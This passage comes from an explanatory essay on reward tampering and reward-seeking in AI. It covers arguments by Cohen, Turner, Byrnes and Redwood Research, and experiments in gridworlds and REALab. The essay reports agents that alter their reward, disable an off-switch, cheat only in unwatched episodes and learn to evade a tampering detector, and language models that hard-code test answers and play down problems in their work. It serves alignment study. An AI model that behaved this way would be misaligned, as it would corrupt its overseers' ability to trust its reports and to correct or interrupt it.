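Cohen then makes the argument without the word "reward". An agent that faces one new game after another must receive some observations that it treats as evidence about what to aim for, such as the score on the screen. Those observations reach it through physical equipment, so it can interfere with them. A chatbot might treat "perfect, that's great" from its user as such evidence, and could then try to control what messages it receives. In Cohen's view, the argument applies even if the agent has no concept of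 a training procedure.

He also replies that if an agent gets far more reward than any person could, it is hard to believe that it does so without trying. He thinks it would take very strong evidence to show otherwise.

The agent in Shah and colleagues' sphere game could see its losses and still followed a bad partner, which makes it a small counterexample to the claim that an agent that observes its reward will use it. Cohen could answer that the agent was far from advanced and that its training had never required it to use that input. But training might not require a more capable player to use it either, if accurate scores never gave the player a reason to treat the scoresheet as more than a record of who won.

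The interviewers also raised the case of humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving many descendants, yet most people don't plan their lives around having as many as possible. Cohen's explanation is that evolution is slow and acts only on situations people have actually faced. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people respond to them. A training procedure with a model of the world, however, can simulate situations that have never occurred and adjust the agent to get high reward in those too. This answer holds only if the simulated situations include ways to get the reward without doing the task.

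### Designs that would break the argument

Cohen recommends looking for agents that violate at least one of the assumptions. The simplest is a myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards. Like the player with five games left in the scoresheet example, it has too little to gain from testing. The time limit also needs protection, because an agent that cares only about the next hour might spend an hour and a half breaking the clock if that would stop the hour from ending.

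Cohen has also proposed sealing a myopic agent in a room with a human operator. The agent cares only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves, and a detector ends the session early if information seems likely to leak out. The agent can learn from earlier sessions without caring about later ones. The design is meant to undercut the argument's assumption that taking over the world is possible. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, which he regards as bad but not disastrous.

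A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. Normal play gives the robot at least 60 under either hypothesis, while the one-game test could leave it with 59.4, so it doesn't test. Waiting for a loss before making a false entry would also give at least 60, which ties with normal play. To rule out that plan, the robot must consider the possibility that false entries lead to something bad. In Cohen's design, the agent considers enough hypotheses that some predict bad results from anything radically new. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place and learns from what follows.

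Cohen would most like people to use imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does that. No person has ever taken over the world, so a good imitation shouldn't either. But it may not exceed human ability. Quantilisation tries to go further by choosing only from the better actions a person might take, such as the best tenth.

Quantilisation becomes risky if the imitation is uncertain and the selection is severe. Suppose the system chooses from only the highest-reward trillionth of the behaviour it predicts from a person. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a strange but highly rewarding plan because it can't rule the plan out, that probability is a million times the size of the portion it chooses from, so the plan can fill the whole portion. The system would then be maximising reward in the ordinary way. Cohen suggests imitators that give no probability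 to actions they aren't confident a person would take, and ask for more demonstrations instead.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* proposes a principle called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent rates possible futures by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards. This would stop a robot from rewriting the rule that gives a reward of 1 for each win on the sheet, but it wouldn't by itself stop the robot from adding false wins, because the existing rule would reward those too.

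In his talk, Russell proposes that the agent treat the reward signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward, so that hijacking the signal would only lose it information. In his essay, he extends this idea to an agent that tries to satisfy human preferences without being sure what they are. Such an agent has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision suggests that it was about to do something they didn't want.

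Cohen thinks the original problem could return here. An agent that infers people's goals from their behaviour has to receive a record of it. One explanation is that people were trying to live well and avoid harm. Another is that they were trying to get human-like actions entered into the machine, which their actions also reliably achieved. An agent that adopted the second explanation would take control of the machine and keep entering such actions. Cohen allows that an agent might find this explanation less plausible from the start than the corresponding one about a camera.

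## The argument that reward trains the player without becoming its goal

From its first game, Cohen's robot plans for reward and only has to find out where it comes from. Alex Turner disputed that starting point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward shapes what an agent does whether or not the agent wants reward, and that agents trained with reward will not come to value it above everything else. He also argued that designers should stop thinking of a reward function as a statement of goals, because it is closer to a schedule for strengthening some behaviour and weakening the rest.

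He restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient training. A model-free agent chooses actions without predicting their consequences. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable if reward followed it. REINFORCE is the simplest method of this kind, and PPO is a popular refinement.

### Reward as a multiplier

The basic update is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

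Here s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and Δθ is the change to them. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction to change those numbers to make the action more probable. α sets the size of the steps, and R is the reward or, in a longer game, the return from that action onwards.

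The network takes in s and outputs probabilities. It can go through a million updates without receiving any information about a reward, because R is not one of its inputs. The training procedure uses R after the action, to scale each update. A reward of 2 doubles the update, a reward of 0 leaves the network unchanged, and a reward of −1 reverses the update's direction.

Suppose a player has three actions: an ordinary winning move, a wasted move, and a move that alters the score counter. The network gives each action a rating. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its rating, divided by the sum of that quantity for all three actions. The ratings start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 0.333. For this kind of policy, the last term of the formula is 1 − π for the action the player took and −π for each of the others.

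The player happens to try the winning move and gets a reward of 1. With α at 1, the rating of that move rises by 1 − 0.333 = 0.667 and the other two ratings fall by 0.333. The probability of the winning move is now 1.948/3.381 = 0.576. The probability of altering the counter has fallen to 0.212, although the player never tried it and it might have paid more. The table shows three ways in which the next game could go:

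| Event | Winning move | Wasted move | Altering the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| First game: winning move, reward 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Second game: winning move, reward 1 | 0.720 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Second game: counter altered, reward 1 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.485 |
| Second game: counter altered, reward 10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

So policy-gradient training can produce a player that alters the counter, and one lucky try may be enough. But the reward for an untried action doesn't affect the update, however large it is. Even the player in the last row has only learned to take an action. Like the noughts-and-crosses player, it would carry on as before if the designers stopped training it and disconnected the reward.

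Punishment has the opposite effect. If the player's first move loses and brings a reward of −1, the probability of that move falls to 0.155 and the probability of altering the counter rises to 0.422. Frequent losses therefore make the player more likely to choose moves it hasn't tried yet.

### Strengthening the thoughts that came before

Turner extends this from actions to the computations behind them. In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would, even though it knows that a press would cause an update, because nothing in its training has strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button.

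To make this easier to see, he suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". It seems natural that an agent would want rewards, but less obvious that it would want updates.

The wall behind the bin may have been blue every time the robot got a reward. Few people would expect the robot to end up wanting blue walls, and Turner sees no more reason to expect it to think about reward. But if such thoughts did lead to a rewarded action, the update would strengthen them. For example, a person who eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" becomes slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that people care about reward to some extent, and he expected capable agents to care about it secondarily.

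He has another reason to think a clever robot would leave the button alone. If it cares about putting rubbish in the bin, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. He thinks many people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason.

A common opposing argument is that training selects agents for getting high reward, and so will produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, for example, selecting for reward also selected for reaching the end wall. This reply counters the claim that reward must become the goal, but it gives no reason to think that reward won't. Turner suggests that the outcome depends on what the network was already using to choose its actions.

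### What exploration finds

An update can only strengthen what the agent has tried. Averaging the formula over the actions that the player might take gives the expected change in the rating of the counter:

α × π(counter) × [R(counter) − average reward]

If altering the counter gives a reward of 10 and the player otherwise averages about 0.9, the bracket is about 9.1, so on average training pulls the player towards altering the counter. But this pull is multiplied by the probability that the player tries it. If that probability is one in a million, the expected change is about 0.000009 per game. This average comes from no change in almost every game and a sudden jump in the rare game where the player alters the counter.

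With that probability, the chance that the player tries the counter at least once is about 10% over 100,000 games and nearly 100% over 10 million. But training changes the probability. Suppose that altering the counter takes ten particular moves in a row. An untrained player that picks each move with probability 1/3 completes the sequence about once in 59,000 attempts. After training on ordinary wins has cut the probability of each move to 5%, the player completes it about once in 10 trillion attempts. A player is therefore most likely to find the counter by chance early in training, and Turner recommended keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can predict what pressing it would do.

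Some reinforcement learning methods come with a proof that they will find the best policy, which in this case means the counter. Such proofs typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner objects that nobody could train a real-world agent this way, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He says that reasoning from these proofs would also imply that a person's learning process would force them to cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

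Critics replied that incomplete exploration protects the intended goal only if the reward matches that goal almost perfectly in the situations the agent does meet. Human ratings never match it that closely. An agent that works out what the rater wants to see can nearly always get a slightly higher rating than one that just does the task, and it can do this without first finding a hidden button.

A small advantage like this changes the network slowly. Suppose a network earns 0.62 on average when it reasons about the rater and 0.60 when it just does the task. With α at 0.01, the averaged update takes about 270,000 steps to move the network from an even split to reasoning about the rater 99% of the time. The starting frequency matters a lot. If the network reasons about the rater only once in a thousand times at first, reaching 99% takes about 2.8 million steps. Other pressures in training,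 such as a penalty that keeps the network simple, might outweigh so small a difference.

### Players that plan

A planning agent can choose to alter the counter without first having done so by chance. If the player's model predicts a reward of 1 for the winning move, 0 for the wasted move and 10 for altering the counter, the player alters the counter in its first game.

Value-based agents, like the ones that played Pong, also choose actions by predicted return, but their predictions come from what they have tried. Suppose such an agent rates winning at 1 and altering the counter, which it has never tried, at 0. After each action, it moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. The agent ignores the counter until a random move alters it. If the reward for that move is 100, the estimate jumps to 10, and from then on the agent prefers altering the counter to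 winning.

Turner agrees that AIXI, the idealised planner, would maximise reward, but he doesn't agree that AlphaZero would. He thinks its search pursues whatever its network has learned to rate highly, which may be something that went along with reward in the past. The planner in the example could predict 10 only if it had learned that the reward is read from the counter. A model trained only on honest games might predict 0 for a board that nobody has won, whatever the counter shows.

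Some systems use the reward function while they act. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second model trained to predict human ratings scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The whole system therefore selects for high scores, even if the network that writes the answers does not have that goal.

Turner's critics also complain that his restriction leaves out the agents that matter, because people plan and a very capable AI presumably would too. Turner guessed that similar lessons would hold for agents that plan, depending on how much of their computation is search.

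### Networks that learn to look for reward

Policy-gradient training can itself produce a network that seeks reward, but it does not always do so. If a machine has two levers and only the left one gives reward, a network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the designers then freeze the network's weights and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling left and gets no reward, as Turner would predict.

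Now suppose that the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and that the designers swap the levers many times during training. The update rule is the same. But when the designers freeze this network and swap the levers again, it pulls the old lever a few times, gets nothing and changes to the other one, because it has learned to treat missing rewards as evidence that the levers have been swapped.

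The number of failures that should make the network switch levers depends on the probabilities. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one does so 20% of the time, and the network starts with a 99% chance of having the good one. A failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so each failure multiplies the odds that the network has the bad one by 4. Those odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures in a row and to 256:99 after four, so a network that had learned the task perfectly would switch after the fourth.

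*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the term mesa-optimizer for a learned network that itself searches for ways to meet some objective. It treats when training produces a mesa-optimizer and what objective the mesa-optimizer will have as separate questions. A player trained with a model-free method may therefore still learn to plan, and its plans may or may not aim at reward.

The lever network follows the reward from lever to lever because it has no other information about which one is rewarded. The agent in Shah and colleagues' sphere game also received its rewards as input, but it could do well by following its partner, and it ignored the rewards. A network seems more likely to use information about reward if its training includes situations where it can't succeed any other way. Cohen's agent, which has to master one unfamiliar game after another, would be in that position. However,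 the lever network has no concept of a counter that it could alter, and it would need that concept before it could tamper with anything.

Researchers also select among training methods. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a forum essay replying to Turner, points out that researchers who design these methods try to build systems that get as much reward as possible across as many tasks as possible, and discard methods that don't. The essay guesses that Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method, would produce something closer to a reward maximiser in the cheese maze than Langosco and colleagues' method did. Turner replied that this human selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Neither the essay nor Turner's reply reported a test.

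### Rewards that judge only what an agent is seen to do

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that most reward functions will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to do something terrible. His argument applies to any reward function that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all reward functions are of this kind, from game scores to human ratings of a chatbot.

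The problem, he argues, is that the penalty applies only to cheating that someone notices. Suppose a player averages 0.60 when it plays honestly, gets 1 if it cheats unnoticed and gets −1 if someone notices. The organisers watch 95% of the games. A player that always cheats averages −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, so training soon stops it. But a player that can tell which games are unwatched, and cheats only in those, averages 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62. This is 0.02 more than it gets from honest play, the same advantage as in the rater example, and some advantage remains as long as the organisers miss any games.

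Byrnes thinks setting traps doesn't solve this. A prisoner caught in several escape attempts still wants to leave. He learns which attempts fail, and if a riot leaves the gate open, he walks out. An AI punished for falling into traps would likewise get better at recognising them. Byrnes also doesn't expect a preference for simple rules to help, because game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

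Byrnes expects sneaky plans to be useful for almost any goal. An AI that wanted to write an excellent scientific paper, for example, could copy itself onto the internet, make money there and pay for more experiments. His argument therefore doesn't require reward to become the goal, and he leaves open whether the AI would want to write a good paper or only to impress the people grading it. Like Turner, he thinks training could give an agent goals other than reward, but he doesn't find that reassuring.

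Byrnes calls his positive argument "not airtight", because training often fails to find the policy with the highest reward. The argument is about a future AI that learns and plans somewhat as the brain does, which is outside the scope of Turner's essay. He thinks today's language models owe most of their ability to pretraining, the earlier stage in which they learn to predict text, and that training on human ratings is too weak to make them scheme. He is more worried about training that rewards a model for passing automatic checks. Models trained this way already lie and cheat, and he thinks more of it would dilute the good behaviour they picked up in pretraining.

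### Turner's second essay

By 2025, language models were well known for cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. He answered in December with *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

Turner argued that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is specification gaming. For example, a model that has to write a function and knows which tests it will face may write code that just returns the expected answer for each test. The other is reward optimisation, in which the AI tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function so that it always gives the maximum. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about. He cites as evidence an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered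 its own reward function.

He is cautious about inferring a model's goals from what it writes while reasoning, because the same sentence can have different explanations. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or value reward itself.

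Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if thoughts about reward occurred early in training, and that an agent at that stage would know nothing about reward. That may be true of a robot that starts from scratch. A language model, however, trains on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early enough for an update to strengthen them. In the example of the rater, the robot would start at one in a thousand, and the language model would start much nearer to an even split.

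He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of how pretraining affects what models know. He also suspects that a model which has read that clever AIs always chase reward may start to behave that way. He thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser unprompted. He said he would be proved wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication showed a system trained by reinforcement learning that met three conditions. First, when given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, the system chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. Second, this behaviour comes from standard training, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples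 of doing so. Third, the system tries to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is about the cause. To refute it, a result would have to meet all of those conditions and at least one of three others: someone replicates it in a model that never read about AI, it persists after researchers reliably remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

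These conditions are stricter than the definition in Turner's first essay. A model that always chose reward over the task, but never tried to influence how the reward was assigned, would have counted as a reward optimiser in 2022 but would not count against the new prediction. People could also disagree about what belongs to the reward signal. One reply to the essay described a model that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. Another reply classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so not part of the reward itself. But Cohen predicts that a capable agent will interfere with the camera, so a case that confirms his argument might not count against Turner's prediction.

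Models trained to exploit weak graders don't necessarily acquire a general goal. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned a wide range of cheating strategies through reinforcement learning, along with "some light drive" to use them instead of trying honestly. The model sometimes found new tricks in new settings, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. This is roughly what one would expect if updates strengthen particular strategies, though even a light drive to succeed is a little more than a collection of habits.

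### Partial fitness-seekers

Some people agree with Turner that current models aren't pure reward optimisers but think he understates how close they have come. One reply to his second essay argues that models such as OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", at least in programming, and will invent tricks for it that training never rewarded. Their idea of the task can include tampering with the tests, so it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The writer doubts that o3 would seize its own reward signal if it could, but expects more training to push capable models at least part of the way towards being "some kind of fitness-seeker".

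The term comes from work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines how far acting on a given motivation would cause training to preserve it. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the rewards are stored, and edits the file. If the training procedure doesn't use that file, the edited number never multiplies an update, so editing the file doesn't make the agent more likely to edit it again. If the agent instead raised the R in the update formula, training would strengthen its tendency to do so.

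Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), applies the idea to several motivations that are easy to confuse with each other. An agent might want to get reward over the whole episode, to get a high return on its current action, or to be the version of the model that the developers deploy. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of the episode, and in that case the first two kinds of agent behave identically. They can behave differently if rewards also arrive during the episode. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an action can bring either 1 point now or 1.05 points ten steps later. An agent that adds up the points for the episode waits for the 1.05 points, while one that cares about the discounted return on its current action takes the 1 point, because the later reward is worth only 0.95 to it.

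An agent that wants to be deployed would even give up reward if a high score made the developers suspicious. Mallen warns that developers who train away every visible sign of reward-seeking may end up with this kind of agent, which is harder to detect.

Mallen argues that training might favour fitness-seekers because they have a single goal that works in every training task, and because they don't need the extra reasoning of a schemer, which seeks reward only to serve some distant plan. Training could also produce what he calls a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together score just as well. It is unclear how much simpler a single goal would be than a kludge. "Do well on this test" is a very short instruction, but an agent still has to learn how to do well on each test, and that may be nearly all of what it learns. Mallen himself says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers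 will arise.

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, Mallen called the misbehaviour of current models "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. He says they hard-code answers to tests, train on data reserved for testing and play down problems in their work. This behaviour falls well short of the consistent preference for reward over the task in Turner's prediction. Mallen thinks much of the danger comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. They may do careful work only where someone can check it, which would be a serious problem if people relied on them for AI safety research.

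He also proposes a direct way to look for agents that want reward on the current episode, which he calls an honest test. The developers give an AI real control over its own training inside an isolated system, tell it so truthfully, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about its current reward should take the offer, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards, while an agent that cares about winning games has no reason to. But the AI may not believe the offer. If an agent that wants reward suspects that the developers will interrupt it and punish it for accepting, it may decline to protect its reward, and the test would then fail to detect it.

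## Game worlds in which the agent can reach its own reward

The boat and the CoinRun agent could not change the process that scored them. Since 2017, researchers have built small game worlds where an agent can change its own reward with ordinary moves, and have trained agents in them to see what they learn.

### True and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the problem. Every situation has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one, and in most situations the two are equal. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. The boat in the lagoon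 also fits this description, so "corruption" covers badly written rules as well as tampering.

Random errors in a reward average out over time. The error in the shower doesn't, because it is the same on every visit.

Everitt and colleagues proved that without further assumptions an agent cannot learn which observed rewards are false. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per minute in the shower and 0.6 per minute when it bakes cakes. At least two worlds would produce those observations:

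| World | True reward per minute in the shower | True reward per minute baking | Best total in 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shower reward is false | 0 | 0.6 | 60 |
| The cake reward is false | 1 | 0.4 | 100 |

A robot that only bakes gets the best possible total in the first world but falls 60 short in the second. A robot that only showers falls 60 short in the first. However the robot divides its time, its shortfalls in the two worlds add up to 60, so it falls at least 30 short in one of them. The proof similarly pairs every true reward function with a mirror image, 1 minus the original, that can produce the same observations. Any agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half of the largest possible loss.

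Cohen's agent could find out by experiment whether its reward followed the box or the camera. The same experiment wouldn't help this robot, because it would reveal what determines the observed reward but not which reward the designers intended.

Designers therefore have to assume some limit on how much of the reward can be false. For example, they might assume that rewards are reliable whenever the robot is back in the laboratory, and corrupt in only a few situations elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues found that agents which tried to allow for corruption could still do almost as badly as possible, even under such assumptions and in worlds with no traps and plenty of true reward.

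Agents did better when they could get information about a situation while they were somewhere else. Someone could tell the robot in the kitchen that standing in the shower is worthless, and the faulty sensor would not affect the message. Quantilisation can also help if true high rewards greatly outnumber false ones. If 99 situations have a genuinely high reward and one has a false one, a random choice among them lands on the false one 1% of the time, while an agent that looks for the highest reward may choose it directly.

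### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns several such problems into games on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent moves one square at a time for up to 100 steps. Each game gives the agent an observed reward to learn from and keeps a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want.

In the tomato game, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its square. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out on each step, so about 54% of untended plants would still be watered after 20 steps, and about 5% after 100. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent. If the agent stands on a particular square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered, so the agent gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out. The hidden score counts the tomatoes that are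 actually watered.

Leike and colleagues tested A2C, an actor–critic method, and Rainbow, which learns a value for each action. They trained each method in 20 runs of a million steps each and discarded the worst quarter. Both methods learned to use the bucket and received high observed rewards but low hidden scores.

Rainbow's moves were entirely random at the start of training, and on such a small grid a random walk would soon reach the bucket. After that, the high reward was enough to make the agent return. Leike and colleagues concede that the agent cannot know that the bucket is a cheat. As far as it can tell, the square might turn on a sprinkler. The agent therefore learned what its observations supported, and the experiment is poor evidence that it prefers false rewards to real ones.

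Another of the games has an off switch. The direct route to the goal passes through a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the direct route as 8 steps, for a reward of 42, and the detour as 12 steps, for 38. An agent that freezes loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29, and the detour is far better for an agent that wants reward.

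A2C and Rainbow had the same reward function, but only A2C learned to press the button that stops people from interrupting it. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions because of how it updated its estimates. The freeze replaces the agent's chosen move with one that goes nowhere, and Rainbow lowered its estimate only for the replacement move. Its estimate for the move it would have made stayed high, so it still rated the direct route highly.

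### Language models in the same gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these games to four language models. The prompts showed the grid and listed the available actions but did not mention any objective or reward. In the tomato game, the average scores were:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
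| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao regard the gaps as consistent with models exploiting the bucket. But a model that was told nothing about a reward can hardly be pursuing it, and may have walked onto the bucket because it misunderstood the map. In the off-switch game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the interruption square for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after being frozen that it had picked the item up.

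The gap between the observed and hidden scores can also mislead. In a game called Absent Supervisor, a short cut to the goal crosses a penalty square. The observed score subtracts 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes, while the hidden score always subtracts them. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 observed and 13.39 hidden, and a gap of about 15 results when a player takes the short cut in nearly every unsupervised episode. But the models also took it in supervised episodes and lost the 30 points. The long way round would have scored 41 on both measures, so GPT-5-mini lost observed reward by ignoring the supervisor.

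Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. They did this for Absent Supervisor and a small version of the boat race, but not for the tomato game. Before training, the models scored near the floor in both games and showed no such gap. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, which suggests it had learned to take the short cut only when nobody was there to punish it. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which looks more like taking the short cut every time.

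In the boat race, an agent gains 3 points for entering an arrow square in the right direction and loses 1 on every step. All four models learned to step on and off a single arrow repeatedly. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Over a 50-step episode, this loop could earn at most about 25, the same as sailing round the course, so training didn't favor laps over the loop once the models had found it. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't prevent the similar failure in Absent Supervisor, and neither did a longer record of past moves or finer assignment of credit to individual steps.

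### Changing the rule or its inputs

An agent can tamper with its reward function or with the information that the function uses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats these as separate problems because they need different remedies. A robot tampers with the function if it rewrites the program that scores its games or manipulates the people who update that program. The agent under the bucket has tampered with the information, because the function still counts watered tomatoes correctly but is given a false view of them.

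To illustrate the first problem, the paper uses a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The reward on each step is

R = (diamond setting) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting) × (rocks in the goal area)

Two squares on the map set the rewards for diamonds and rocks, and each flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the game starts with a mistaken rule that rewards rocks. If the agent visits a square that represents the user, the user restores the intended settings. With two rocks and one diamond in the goal area, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, but an agent that has set both squares to +1 gets 3. An agent that plans for the highest observed reward therefore changes the settings and collects everything.

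In the paper, an agent has an incentive to cause something if it can do so and doing so would raise its observed reward. The paper's diagram for finding incentives has arrows from each thing to the things it can affect. If no chain of arrows leads from an action through the reward function to a later reward, the agent has no incentive to change the function, however capable it is. If there is such a chain, an incentive is possible but not certain, because the effect an arrow represents may be zero.

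In current-RF optimisation, the agent judges the future by its current reward function, so it has no incentive to set both numbers to +1. But the current function in this game is wrong, and an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A variant plans as if its current function would govern all its later moves, even though it won't. This agent sees no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the numbers, and it then collects diamonds.

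In another design, the agent treats the user's behaviour as evidence about the intended reward. It visits the user as soon as possible, since the information helps it do the right task, but it might also interrogate the user by force. The designers must also specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this. A further design avoids that difficulty by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

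None of these designs would keep the agent away from the bucket. The paper proposes separate principles for inputs and argues that the two kinds together can remove both incentives, under certain assumptions. One assumption is that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. For example, if others would cooperate only with an agent that had a certain reward function, the agent could gain by adopting that function.

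The analysis also assumes that the agent maximises observed reward, which Turner disputes. It identifies what would benefit such an agent but does not establish whether a given training method produces one.

### A score stored in two blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent walks about and picks up apples. Rewards pass through objects in that world instead of a separate channel. A program sends each reward by moving a block, and the agent's training procedure reads the reward from the distance between that block and another. Both blocks obey the same simulated physics as everything else in the room, so the agent can push, carry or throw them.

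Suppose the base block stands at position 0. To deliver a reward of 1, the program puts the second block, the offset block, at position 1, and the training procedure reads a difference of 1. If the agent throws the offset block to position 8, the next reading is 8, but the program puts the block back for the following reward. Moving the base block has a lasting effect, because the program still places the offset block relative to the base's original position. If the agent drags the base to −5, every later reward reads 5 points too high, which adds 1,500 points over 300 steps.

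In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if any reading differed from the intended number by more than 10. The standard agent walked straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. Its observed rewards totaled roughly 300 times those of an agent with a secure reward channel.

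The agent with the secure channel earned a true return of 14.8. It disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain by doing so. The measure of tampering therefore includes accidents, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate these from deliberate interference.

Punishing detected tampering is an obvious remedy, but it can teach an agent to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, and it detected all the tampering in new examples from a standard agent. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.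 The researchers point out that designers who relied on the detector's reports might think they had solved the problem.

### Asking about one action while taking another

The more successful remedy replaces rewards with a supervisor's approval, a score for a proposed action that already takes the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent then needs to maximise only the next score, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This alone reduced tampering, because the agent gained nothing by crossing the room to reach the blocks. But it still picked up a block when its search for apples took it past one.

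Decoupled approval adds one step. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one of them and asks the supervisor about the other. The policy-gradient update becomes

Δθ = α · d · ∇ log π(k|s)

where k is the action the agent asked about and d is the approval it reads from the blocks, which may be false.

Suppose an agent can either gather apples, which deserves an approval of 1, or move a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever the blocks show next. The agent is equally likely to choose either. The readings are:

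| The agent asks about | Reading if it gathers apples | Reading if it moves the block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering apples | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Moving the block | 0 | 10 | 5 |

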